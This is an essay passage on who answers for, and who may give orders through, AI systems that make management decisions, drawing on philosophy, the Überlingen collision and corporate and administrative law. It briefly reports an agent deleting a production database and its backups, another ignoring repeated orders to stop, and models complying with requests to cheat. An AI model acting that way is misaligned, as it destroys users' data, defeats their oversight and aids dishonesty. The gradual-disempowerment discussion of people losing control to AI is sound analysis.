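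Matthias did not think a human checker would close the gap. He gave the example of software for diagnosing lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, and remarked that nobody would need the software if an expert were available to check every diagnosis. In other cases the machine is too fast to supervise, or has information that its supervisor lacks. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists recent failures of control. In one, an agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, an agent running on the OpenClaw software kept mass-deleting a Gmail inbox despite repeated commands to stop.

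Sparrow applied the problem to war. Suppose an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The programmers may have warned the buyers of its limitations, and in any case they built it to make its own choices. The commander sent it out but did not choose the target. The weapon can't be punished. Sparrow compared the weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape the commander's control but too young to be fully responsible. A just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. Having a human approve every attack would avoid the problem for a time, but he expected combat to become too fast for that.

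One reply is that the person who delegates controlled the decision to delegate. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for them. Sparrow objected that this treats a weapon that chooses its targets as if it were merely inaccurate. The comparison with artillery seems fairer in an office, where an employer can test the system, restrict what it may do, read its logs and withdraw it. Matthias observed that a statistic such as "97 per cent of lifts run close to their best" does not guarantee against errors, and so does not settle who is responsible for one. But it is the evidence the building's owner needs to defend the choice of lift.

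Others accept that people lack control over autonomous weapons and look for a way to hold someone responsible anyway. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Because that person has volunteered, the proposal weakens Sparrow's worry that it would be unfair to hold the commander responsible. But volunteering doesn't help anyone explain what the machine did, and a junior employee whose job requires them to "volunteer" has little choice.

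Goetze starts with the example of parents. When a child breaks a neighbour's window, we expect the parents to apologise, explain, discipline the child and put things right, even though we don't blame them as if they had thrown the ball. Goetze attributes this duty to "moral entanglement", a tie so close that it is unclear where one party's agency ends and the other's begins. Goetze argues that developers and the firms that deploy their systems have such a tie to those systems through their professional roles, and that they should replace a system if they can't explain its decisions.

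Neither reply identifies anyone who deserves punishment. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), which surveys the debate, credits the philosopher John Danaher with analysing these "retribution gaps" in criminal law. Such a gap would be terrible after a massacre, but an explanation, an apology and a correction are most of what anyone could reasonably want after a wrongly refused purchase order or a bad rota. The responsibility gap is therefore a much stronger objection to autonomous weapons than to most AI approvals and assignments.

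### Blaming the nearest person

In practice, people may fill the gap in accountability by blaming whichever human is involved. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants. The studies described a two-member bank lending team that had made a mistake, such as rejecting applicants unfairly, without indicating which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, participants gave the human worker 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. They did so even when they had to imagine being that worker. The researchers attribute this to people seeing an AI as less autonomous than a human teammate.

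The scenarios were imaginary and the studies were not preregistered. People also do not always excuse the AI. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), when the AI had a moderate amount of freedom, participants put more blame on whichever party carried out a hack, human or AI.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with little control can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had let a recurring fault in the pipes continue for weeks.

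Thirty years later, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring it. They pulled the nose up when they should have pushed it down. At extreme angles the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so the warning started again each time the pilots began to correct their mistake. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on that plane. News reports concentrated on the pilots. American rules make a pilot directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Elish writes that control has been distributed but "responsibility has not scaled accordingly".

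Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and months of investigation preceded the publicity. Elish suggests that crumple zones form most easily right after a dramatic accident in which the operator could see that something was wrong but could not do enough about it.

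AI is creating more such jobs. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who has become the "human in the loop" for a medical chatbot and is blamed for not catching a harmful recommendation. The warehouse manager with three hundred orders to approve before lunch is in a similar position. If one order is for forty pallets instead of four, the manager's name is on the approval. Disciplining the manager would formally satisfy the IBM rule, but the manager can't explain the order, and the software will prepare the next one the same way.

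Elish thinks it reasonable to hold people accountable, and does not conclude that we should hold machines accountable instead. She wants more attention to those who designed, bought and managed the system. Keeping a person in place merely to take the blame makes accountability worse, because an inquiry can stop at that person. An approver should have the time, information and authority to refuse, and there is evidence that many human reviewers lack these.

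### What delegating does to the person who delegates

An accountable delegator is a good safeguard only if delegating doesn't much change how that person behaves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments across four studies, published in *Nature* as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the basic task, people saw ten die rolls and reported the results. A reported 1 earned one cent and a reported 6 earned six cents, whatever the die had shown. The first study randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple machine in one of three ways.

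| Who reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Machine following rules | Specified what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Machine trained on examples | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| Machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

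The second study had 801 participants, and those outside the control group could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, which may exaggerate the drop, but the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported rolls directly.

The researchers argue that people avoid cheating partly to avoid seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine, whereas writing "if the die shows 1, report 6" makes it impossible to miss what they are doing. But even writing explicit rules made people less honest than reporting for themselves, which the researchers had not expected.

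In the later studies, people gave ordinary written instructions to either a human agent or a language model. They asked both for cheating about as often in the die-roll task, and asked the model for slightly more in a tax version. Compliance differed more. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied in roughly 25 to 40 per cent of cases, though refusing cost them money. The language models complied in about 95 per cent of cases in the die-roll task and about 60 per cent in the tax task, where undeclared income meant less for the Red Cross. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating, added to the end of the user's instructions.

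Those models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The finding about goals and dials should stay relevant longer because it concerns people, though the sums were tiny. Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent than in person. The effect seems to depend a good deal on how people delegate and what they delegate.

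The results suggest that a manager's vaguest instructions are the most dangerous. "Make a profit" is much closer to the dial than to the list of rules. A manager who answers only for explicit orders can most easily escape blame by setting a goal and asking no questions, so managers should also answer for the goal and for foreseeable ways of reaching it. A human subordinate might refuse a dishonest order, and replacing that person with an obedient machine removes a check that rules about the manager's accountability can't fully restore. A written prompt is harder to deny than a spoken instruction, however, and Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

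Other people do not seem to excuse someone for relying on AI, so delegators may find it easier to excuse themselves than to persuade others. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants could give up some of their own pay to punish someone who had acted selfishly, and they punished followers of AI advice as much as followers of human advice. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that people found an unfair division of money less acceptable when a machine made it on someone's behalf than when a person made it.

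### The version that survives

The 1979 argument fails because a decider need not be the one who is accountable. A narrower argument avoids that mistake:

1. For every management decision, some person or organisation must be able to explain it, face judgement on it and bear the consequences.
2. No AI system can yet do all of this itself.
3. Therefore an AI system should make management decisions only where an identified person or organisation answers for them, and has enough control over the delegation for that to be fair.

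Enough control means choosing the system's goals and limits, having records of what it did, and being able to stop it or withdraw its authority. It does not require approving each decision. A bank can answer for millions of card payments that none of its staff looked at. The argument rules out an agent that keeps going after its owner tells it to stop, and an approver who is there only to take the blame. It also counts against the way Normandin lost his job. Amazon could bear the consequences of a wrongful dismissal, but a letter citing his scores does not explain why locked gates should have counted against him.

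Better AI would make these conditions easier to meet, since a system that reported its reasons accurately would help its owner explain them. But better AI would not by itself give the system anything to lose. If legislatures required agents to hold registered capital, an agent might have something to lose and could pay for some of its own mistakes. Even then, somebody would have given the agent its goal, and the people it harmed could still ask that person why.

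## Whether better judgement gives a right to give orders

A hospital can be accountable for everything its scheduling software does, but that doesn't explain why a nurse should work the hours it assigns. If the software is good, the obvious explanation is that patients and colleagues will be better off. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes the rota binding. If it does, AI systems could gain the right to give orders simply by improving; otherwise, even a flawless system might only give good advice.

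### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz made the best-known case that better judgement can be enough for a right to give orders. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asked how anyone could be right to subject their will to someone else's. The anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff had argued in 1970 that nobody could, because rational people have a duty always to act on their own view of right and wrong, and they neglect it if they do something merely because they were ordered to. Raz replied that people can use their own judgement to conclude that someone else's is better, and that insisting on deciding alone sometimes makes them act worse.

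He called his account the service conception, because it treats authority as a service to the people under it. It has five steps:

1. People have reasons to act before anyone gives them orders. Nurses have reason to be on the ward when patients need them.
2. An authority should base its directions on those reasons. Raz called this the dependence thesis.
3. A direction normally binds people if they are likely to act on their reasons better by accepting it as binding than by working out what to do themselves. This is the normal justification thesis.
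4. A binding direction replaces the reasons it rests on, as with the supervisor's order to start with aisle 7.
5. None of this holds where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well. This is the independence condition.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the last step with a man called Alf. A team of government psychologists might choose better friends for Alf than he would, but it is still better that he choose them himself.

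Raz wrote about one person's authority over another, but these steps don't require the authority to be a person. Adams writes in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority* that critics fear the account would put "reliable computers", personal trainers and cooking instructors in charge of us.

### An AI that writes the rota

Suppose a hospital compares an AI scheduler with a ward manager over 1,000 shifts. The hospital counts a shift as correct if enough nurses with the right skills are on duty, everyone has had enough rest, and nobody has more than a fair share of nights. The manager gets 900 right and the AI gets 960.

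| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager right | 875 | 25 | 900 |
| Manager wrong | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

Always following the AI cuts a manager's mistakes from 100 to 40, and overruling it at every disagreement brings them back to 100. On 110 shifts, exactly one of the two is right. The manager may feel sure about all 110 but is right about only 25. This is the point of Raz's fourth step, since the old mistakes come back if the manager weighs everything again each time.

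Some of the AI's mistakes will be obvious, such as a shift for a nurse who phoned in sick an hour ago. Suppose the manager overrules only what look like obvious mistakes. This fixes 12 of the 25 shifts but spoils 2 of the 85, leaving the ward with 970 correct shifts. Raz allowed for this by saying that people should depart from a rule only in clear cases, which they can spot without reconsidering every case. *Against Deference to Authority* argues that an automatic habit of obeying the state, which people can break when necessary, would probably have better results than excluding their own reasons, so Raz's own test doesn't support exclusion. On the ward, both sides would have the manager nearly always follow the AI, but they disagree about whether the manager is under its authority or just has a sensible habit.

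Authority over the nurses depends on a different comparison, with how well they would do if they chose their own hours. They would do badly, because none of them would know what the others had chosen. If they got 600 shifts right on their own, the AI would pass the test easily, but so would the manager. If the AI puts a nurse on Tuesday and the manager puts the same nurse on Wednesday, the normal justification thesis doesn't settle which instruction the nurse must follow.

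Raz thought that the ability to coordinate people was a major reason, perhaps the main one, why political authorities could be legitimate. A rota also depends on coordination, because it works only if most people follow the same one. A nurse who follows the AI's rota while the others follow the manager's may turn up to a full shift and leave another one short. The AI's figure of 960 therefore applies only to a ward that already follows its rota, and a ward will usually do that only if the hospital has told the staff to.

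Even then, the AI's authority would be limited. Few nurses have a strong interest in personally deciding how many people the ward needs on Tuesday night, but they do have one in deciding whether to go part-time to look after a parent. The AI would have no authority over that decision, even if it could predict which choice the nurse would regret. The hospital must also measure the right things. If it counted cheap decisions as correct, a score of 960 would not show that the nurses were acting better on their own reasons. Within those limits, Raz's view seems to imply that the AI could have real authority over the ward.

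### What makes the expert boss

David Estlund thought this kind of reasoning moved too quickly from expertise to power. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and called the mistake the expert/boss fallacy. He did not deny that some people know better than others, but he argued that political authority needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are.

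On the ward, a nurse with small children and a nurse without may disagree in this way about what share of nights is fair, and would score the same rota differently. The AI's score of 960 then partly reflects the views of whoever wrote the scoring rule. But this doesn't discredit the whole score, because a shift with nobody qualified to give the drugs is a mistake by any reasonable standard. Estlund's objection is strongest where the scoring involves values, and staff could help write those parts of the rule.

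Himma, in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me* (2007), argues similarly against Raz. If I would do better by following your directions, I have a reason to treat them like good advice, but that doesn't give you a right to issue them. The philosopher Stephen Darwall gives the example of a financial adviser whose clients would be richer if they followed every instruction. A client who ignores one may be foolish, but the adviser has no standing to demand obedience, and the client doesn't have to answer to the adviser for refusing.

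Raz could answer that clients are free not to pursue money, so the adviser's instructions apply only if they want to make it. Nurses lack that freedom because they have duties to patients. Raz also separated a duty to follow directions from the right of whoever gives them to be obeyed, and claimed only to have explained the duty. This separation seems odd with a human manager, whom we expect to be able to complain about disobedience, but more natural with software. A nurse who skips a shift on the AI's rota wrongs the patients and the colleague who has to stay late, but we need not suppose that the nurse also wrongs the AI.

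Estlund also accepted that people can come under authority without agreeing to it. He imagined a flight attendant who is helping the injured after a crash and tells a passenger to do as she says. Estlund argued that if it would be wrong for the passenger to refuse her authority, refusing doesn't release him from it. In a similar example from Adams, two hikers, one of them a doctor, find injured strangers far from help. The other hiker should do what the doctor says. In both cases, the person who must obey already had a duty to help, and expertise determines how to carry it out.

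Adams makes this a general condition, arguing that people can have authority over others only if those others already have a duty that outweighs their right to run their own lives. Trainers and cooking instructors don't meet this condition, however good they are. Consent can create the duty, so an employment contract can satisfy the condition. The ward AI might then meet it too, but only partly because of its score. The nurses' contracts and their duties to patients would also be part of the reason.

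Thomas Christiano poses a harder case for Raz, adapted from an example of Bernard Williams's. The Nazis ask their opponent George to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he would be worse at it than anyone else they might appoint. By following their orders, he slows weapons production more than he could by refusing. Raz's test seems to give the Nazis authority over George, which is hard to believe. In a milder version, criminals could seize a hospital's scheduling system and issue excellent rotas while they waited for a ransom. The nurses might do best to follow the rotas, but the criminals would have no right to give orders. Something about how the authority came to be in charge must matter too.

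### Whether software can fill a supervisor's role

Raz asked mainly when it makes sense to obey. Adams argues that this leaves out half of the relationship, because whoever demands obedience must also be entitled to it. When a stranger tells a smoker in the street to stop, the natural reply is "Just who do you think you are?", even if the stranger is right about smoking. A command puts one person above another and involves asking the subordinate to become vulnerable to the superior's choices. Adams therefore adds that an authority must be trustworthy and must understand and accept the responsibility of command.

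He explains the second of these with the story that Immanuel Kant's neighbours planned their day around his regular walk. Kant did them no wrong by staying at home if he didn't know this, but they could have felt betrayed if he had demanded that they rely on his walk. Staff are required to rely on a rota in the same way, and a nurse who has arranged childcare around it is vulnerable to late changes. A manager who makes a late change knows roughly how much trouble it causes, whereas an AI might make it because one more shift would then count as correct.

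Software can allow for the nurse's vulnerability without understanding it, though, because a programmer can make late changes count heavily against a rota. It might even be more dependable than a tired manager. Adams could reply that reliably considering the nurse is different from accepting responsibility. Today's models can write a convincing sentence accepting responsibility, but that gives them no means of compensating the nurse. If Adams is right, the AI has no authority of its own, and any authority behind the rota belongs to someone at the hospital who does accept responsibility.

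*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp et al., 2025) starts from the roles that AI systems fill. The norms between employer and employee differ from those between siblings or neighbours because each relationship combines functions such as hierarchy, care and exchange differently. The paper argues that differences between AI and people, such as AI's lack of conscious experience and immunity to fatigue, affect which functions an AI can perform. An AI supervisor could patiently answer a nurse's questions at three in the morning, but it couldn't cover the shift or know from experience what a fifth night in a row is like. An AI might therefore be good at allocating work but bad at looking after people, and its accuracy at allocation would be little evidence of how well it could do the rest of a supervisor's job.

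### Who answers when people obey

David Owens finds a different gap in Raz's account. He argues in *What Is the Problem with Authority?* that a binding command also transfers responsibility from the subordinate to the superior. Suppose a soldier hesitates to confiscate a car, torn between the army's needs and the owner's rights, and an officer then orders it. The soldier can now send the angry owner to the officer. If the army turns out not to need the car, the soldier may regret taking it but need not ask for forgiveness.

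Requests work differently from orders, even when they create obligations. If Tom asks his friend James to help him move house, loyalty may oblige James to go. But when James's family complain that he has deserted them for the day, he can't just refer them to Tom, because he still chose between his friend and his family.

The transfer of responsibility has limits. The soldier must check that the officer has the authority, and can't excuse an atrocity by pointing to an order. The soldier also answers for how the confiscation goes, and for the choice of car if the officer left it open. Some philosophers doubt that a declaration can transfer responsibility, since blame seems to depend on what people knew and did. Owens answers that if a command can change what we have a duty to do, it is not very surprising that it can also change who answers for doing it. This argument is better support for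 the idea's coherence than for its truth. Adams holds a view that is easier to accept, that a commander becomes responsible without the subordinate becoming less responsible.

On either view, the superior has to take responsibility, and it is unclear how an AI could. Suppose a rota written by an AI leaves one nurse alone with twenty patients, and a patient falls while the nurse is busy with another. If the hospital blames the nurse, the nurse becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over. If the inquiry attributes the fall to the AI and goes no further, nobody is held responsible, which is known as a "responsibility gap".

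The best reply is that the responsibility can pass through the AI to the hospital. Owens defines a command as needing an intention to oblige someone, but the hospital can supply that intention by making the rota binding. A delivery firm does the same when it orders its drivers to follow the satnav. Owens considers whether responsibility might end with a whole institution, though he thinks it reasonable to blame the individual officer as well.

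The argument allows an AI to write orders, but it counts against an employer who requires staff to follow the software and then blames them for following it. If the hospital won't take responsibility for the rota, it should let the nurses treat the rota as advice.

Owens also uses responsibility to distinguish employees from contractors. A cab driver may agree to an exact route in advance, but the passenger can't add orders on the way. A chauffeur may choose the route but has to accept new instructions, and the employer is responsible for the resulting journeys. By this reasoning, a company whose app keeps issuing binding instructions during a job takes on responsibility for what its drivers do to follow them.

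### The right people

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, sets the most demanding conditions for justifying power. By power he means the ability to shape other people's options or beliefs when they can't do the same to you. He thinks it needs justifying even when it is used well, because it threatens individual liberty, equality between people, and their ability to govern themselves together. Good results can sometimes outweigh these objections but don't remove them. To remove them, the right people must use power for the right ends and in the right way.

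Using power in the right way means using no more than its purpose requires, following rules that people know in advance, and letting them see the reasons for a decision and challenge it. When power is used to govern, the right people to exercise it are those whom the governed have authorised through democratic processes. Lazar rejects the view that competence alone gives a right to exercise power. Scott Hershovitz had earlier raised a related objection in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority*, that the normal justification thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate.

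Authorisation has to be public as well. Lazar imagines a town that picks 100 litter constables at random by computer, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up some litter. The town meant to give the constable authority, but Lazar thinks it has failed because nobody can confirm it. Staff who get a message from an AI agent could be in the same position. They need to be able to find out who put the agent in charge, what it is in charge of, and whether it still is.

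Hardly any workplace is a democracy. If only democratic authorisation could give someone the right to give orders, most human managers would lack that right too, and the argument would give no special reason to prefer them to AI. Lazar avoids this problem by letting the standards vary with the stakes and the kind of power. The standards for a ward rota are probably much lower than those for a welfare agency or a large social media platform. For modest powers, a published decision by the hospital, agreed with the staff and open to challenge, could be enough.

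The right to exercise power would then belong to the hospital, which would have chosen to exercise it through an AI. This meets Lazar's condition only if the hospital can explain how the system decides. The explanation needn't cover every shift, but it should let a reasonably competent person tell whether the hospital is using its power properly. An AI whose workings the hospital can't explain at all would not meet the condition, even if it got all 1,000 shifts right.

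### The voice that overrules the controller

In aviation, a machine's instructions have taken priority over a human air traffic controller's for more than twenty years. Large airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will be closest. If two planes are about to get too close, a recorded voice in the cockpit calls out an instruction such as "climb" or "descend", usually between 15 and 35 seconds before they would meet. When both planes have the system, their units choose opposite directions. TCAS follows fixed rules and doesn't learn.

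On the night of 1 July 2002, two planes were flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One was a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people, many of them children, and the other was a DHL cargo Boeing with two pilots. One controller in Zurich was working two screens alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance had taken the main telephone line and a visual collision warning out of service, and controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger couldn't get through. The Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the planes collided. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system on both planes, instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

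The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. In the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb, but the crew kept descending. The controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions, repeated his order. The planes collided at about 35,000 feet, and all 71 people died. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of the one from TCAS.

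Germany's accident investigators reported in 2004 that the rules on TCAS had been incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual treated air traffic control as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as a backup. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, had clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the TCAS instruction. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the plane's path and, until the conflict is over, is not responsible for keeping it apart from other aircraft affected by its manoeuvre.

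TCAS easily passes Raz's test. At night, with half a minute left, pilots can't judge the other plane's path as well as the system can, and nothing valuable is lost if they don't decide for themselves. But the collision also shows how much good directions can depend on everyone following them. The Boeing's crew did exactly what TCAS required, and their descent took them into the Tupolev. Following the system became safer for each crew once the rule gave them reason to expect the other crew to follow it too.

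Estlund and Himma can point out that the system was about as accurate in 2002 as in 2003, and that the clear duty to follow it over a controller came from a rule that people with recognised authority had adopted. A follower of Raz can reply that they adopted the rule because the system was better at this task, and that nobody would have had a duty to follow an equally official rule to toss a coin. Both points seem right, which suggests that competence is a reason to put a system in charge but isn't enough on its own.

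TCAS fails Adams's condition, since it understands nothing and accepts no responsibility. It still makes sense to say that pilots must obey it, because the rule binds them and TCAS determines what the rule requires at a given moment. This also addresses Owens's worry, since pilots who obey can point to the rule, and the agencies and manufacturers behind the system answer for its design. Engineers later changed the software so that it could reverse its instructions more readily if one crew went the wrong way. TCAS also meets Lazar's conditions reasonably well, since its power is narrow, lasts for seconds and follows a published rule that governments agreed to.

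An AI manager would be much harder to justify in this way. Everyone in both planes wants to avoid a collision, and nobody disputes what counts as one. But a ward's staff may disagree about what is fair, and the hospital may want savings that leave the nurses with less sleep. People also usually have time to reconsider, because a rota can wait an hour and a dismissal can wait a week. The case for forbidding them to overrule the machine is therefore much weaker.

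### When each transfer is sensible

Each of these tests applies to one authority at a time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies through many small transfers to AI, without any system seizing power. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states have served people as well as they have partly because people vote, buy things and make laws, but also because these systems have needed people to run them. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and all of these people can refuse to cooperate.

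If AI takes over more of that work, institutions will have less reason to look after people. Firms and countries that hold back will lose out to competitors. The effects could also spread from one system to another, for example if companies that profit from replacing workers use the money to influence the law. People might keep their votes and formal rights but have less and less influence, until they could no longer reverse the process.

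A health service could hand over its management to AI in stages and pass Raz's test at each one. It might start with rotas and go on to purchasing, admissions, hiring and discipline, and each time the people involved would do better by following the AI. After some years, few managers would have written a rota or be able to judge one, and administrators could no longer put pressure on anyone by threatening to walk out. Raz's test has no obvious way to count this loss, since it concerns how well particular people do on particular matters. His independence condition could perhaps be extended to cover it, if it is important for people to decide some things together even when they would decide them worse.

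One reply is that people have kept a good deal of control while handing decisions to specialists, markets and bureaucracies for centuries. Kulveit and colleagues reasonably answer that those institutions consisted of people, who could strike, leak documents or quietly ignore an order. Their argument is still a forecast. It depends on AI replacing most human work and on voters and governments failing to respond in time, and nobody has seen a whole society lose control in this way.

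A better reply is that the danger is real, and that reducing it depends on whether people can still change the system's goals and take the work back. A hospital that couldn't staff its wards for a week without the AI could hardly switch it off, even with the formal authority to do so. Making a manager approve each rota wouldn't help much, because the approvals would soon become a formality. Refusing a good rota on one ward wouldn't change the wider trend.

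Keeping that ability costs money, and a hospital that pays for it alone may lose out to one that doesn't, which is the competitive pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe. A rule would therefore probably have to apply to every hospital at once. American aviation regulators, for example, require airline pilots to practise flying certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, although the autopilot does most of the flying, and every airline has to bear the cost.

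## Posts and powers the law reserves for people

Pilots must obey TCAS because governments adopted a rule that put it above the controller. Legislatures have adopted the opposite kind of rule for some other posts and powers. Under these rules, a decision has legal effect only if a suitable person makes it, so even an excellent decision by a machine has none.

These rules rest on legal capacity, the ability to hold legal rights and duties and to change them by one's own acts. A person can have the first ability without the second. A five-year-old can inherit a fortune but can't make a will, and any will she writes has no legal effect, however sensible its terms. Lacking capacity is different from breaking a rule such as a speed limit, where the driver is fined but still reaches her destination.

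AI systems currently have neither ability, but this restricts them mainly where a statute creates a post or a power and specifies who may hold it. They can still be used to make contracts, for example. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two computer programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs.

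### Company boards

About two-thirds of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, are incorporated in Delaware. Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* (2024) puts each corporation under a board of one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". A natural person is a human being, so the rule excludes other companies, which are persons only in law, as well as AI systems, whose votes would not count even if stockholders elected them.

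British law is less strict. Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a company to have "at least one director who is a natural person", and other companies can fill the remaining seats. Software can't be a director because it is neither a natural nor a legal person, but a company that always votes as its software recommends could be one. In 2015 Parliament passed a rule that would have required every director to be human, with some exceptions, but governments then left it out of force for years.

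Neither rule makes directors run the company themselves. A Delaware corporation needs only to operate "by or under the direction of" its board, so the board can let officers, and the software they use, set prices, hire staff and approve purchases. The board can also let outsiders decide quite large questions. When Getty Oil merged with Skelly Oil, the boards let a firm of petroleum engineers determine the value of their underground reserves. In *Rosenblatt v. Getty Oil* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found nothing wrong with this and treated an informed decision to delegate as a business judgement like any other.

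A company's board may give most of its authority to a committee, even a committee of one, but every member must be a director. In companies formed since July 1996, a committee must leave it to the full board to change the bylaws or to approve a merger or other step that the statute requires stockholders to vote on.

Even there, the statute doesn't require much thought at the time of the decision. Directors can act without a meeting if they all consent in writing, and each can sign a consent that takes effect upon a later event within 60 days, unless the director withdraws it first. That event could presumably be an AI model's finding that a price is fair. Legally, the directors would have made the decision, although the model's finding triggered it.

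So section 141(b) reserves formal authority and does little about real authority. Delaware courts do forbid a board to abdicate, meaning to give up its ability to direct the company, but this is hard to prove. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a stockholder complained about a contract that let the chief executive leave with a large payment if he judged that the board was interfering unreasonably. The court rejected the claim, since directors often make bargains that limit their later choices. A company that could not operate for a week without its AI might be a better candidate. (Whether directors who relied on a bad recommendation have to pay for it is a matter of liability.)

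Some American lawmakers want to reserve lower-ranking posts for people too. House Bill 469 in the Ohio General Assembly would bar AI systems from serving as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any company or partnership, and would void any such appointment. It has not become law. The bill's official page, *House Bill 469* (Ohio House of Representatives, 2025), lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, and no vote. The bill lapses if the legislature doesn't pass it before its two-year session ends this month. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* contains the same ban, and the House also received an earlier version.

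The word "manager" makes these bills much broader than Delaware's rule. Andon Labs could hardly call Luna the manager of a shop in Columbus. But it could probably call Luna an assistant and let it keep choosing the stock and scheduling the staff, so the ban would affect job titles more than who makes the decisions.

### Decisions by public authorities

Public bodies have less freedom to improvise because they have only the powers the law gives them. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, covers administrative acts, which are binding decisions in individual cases, such as permits or orders to pay. A machine may issue one entirely by itself if a legal provision allows this and the decision involves "neither discretion nor a margin of assessment".

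Discretion means that the law leaves the authority a choice even after the facts are clear. If a statute sets the fee for keeping a dog by the owner's address and number of dogs, a computer can send the bill. Permission to put café tables on a public pavement is usually discretionary, so an official has to weigh the café owner's interest against that of people with pushchairs. A margin of assessment covers judgements that courts mostly leave to the authority, such as an exam mark.

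A city can't easily get round this by programming the computer to refuse all tables on narrow pavements. Under German law, an authority that has discretion but fails to use it makes a legal error, even if it could lawfully have chosen the same result. The city may adopt guidelines, but somebody has to look out for unusual cases.

German legislators have not applied this limit everywhere. The parallel provision in the social security code allows full automation whenever there is no reason for an official to handle the case individually, and it doesn't mention discretion. Both provisions date from the same reform, so the ban on automated discretion looks more like a policy choice than a consequence of what a decision is.

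An Australian court did base a ruling on what counts as a decision. In December 2014 the tax office sent a man named Pintarich a letter that a computer had generated from a template after an officer typed in some details. According to the letter, the office would accept about A$839,000, including interest, by the end of January. He paid. The office then demanded more interest and argued that nobody had decided to waive it.

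In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three Federal Court judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had produced the letter without reaching a conclusion about the interest, so Pintarich had no decision to rely on. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when computers increasingly make decisions without human input.

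Kerr's argument seems the stronger one on automation. The requirement of human thought, which sounds like a protection for citizens, here let the tax office go back on its own letter. If courts applied it to every automated outcome, an agency could disown any result it regretted. People might also struggle to challenge a computer's refusal, because a court that found no decision would have nothing to review.

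A parliament can avoid the problem by treating a program's decision as an official's. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs, under the minister's control, to make decisions that the minister could make. The minister "is taken to have" made whatever the program decides. This is a legal fiction, since the minister may never hear of the applicant, but it gives the applicant a decision to challenge and a person to challenge over it. If the program was not working properly, the next section lets the minister replace its decision with one more favourable to the applicant.

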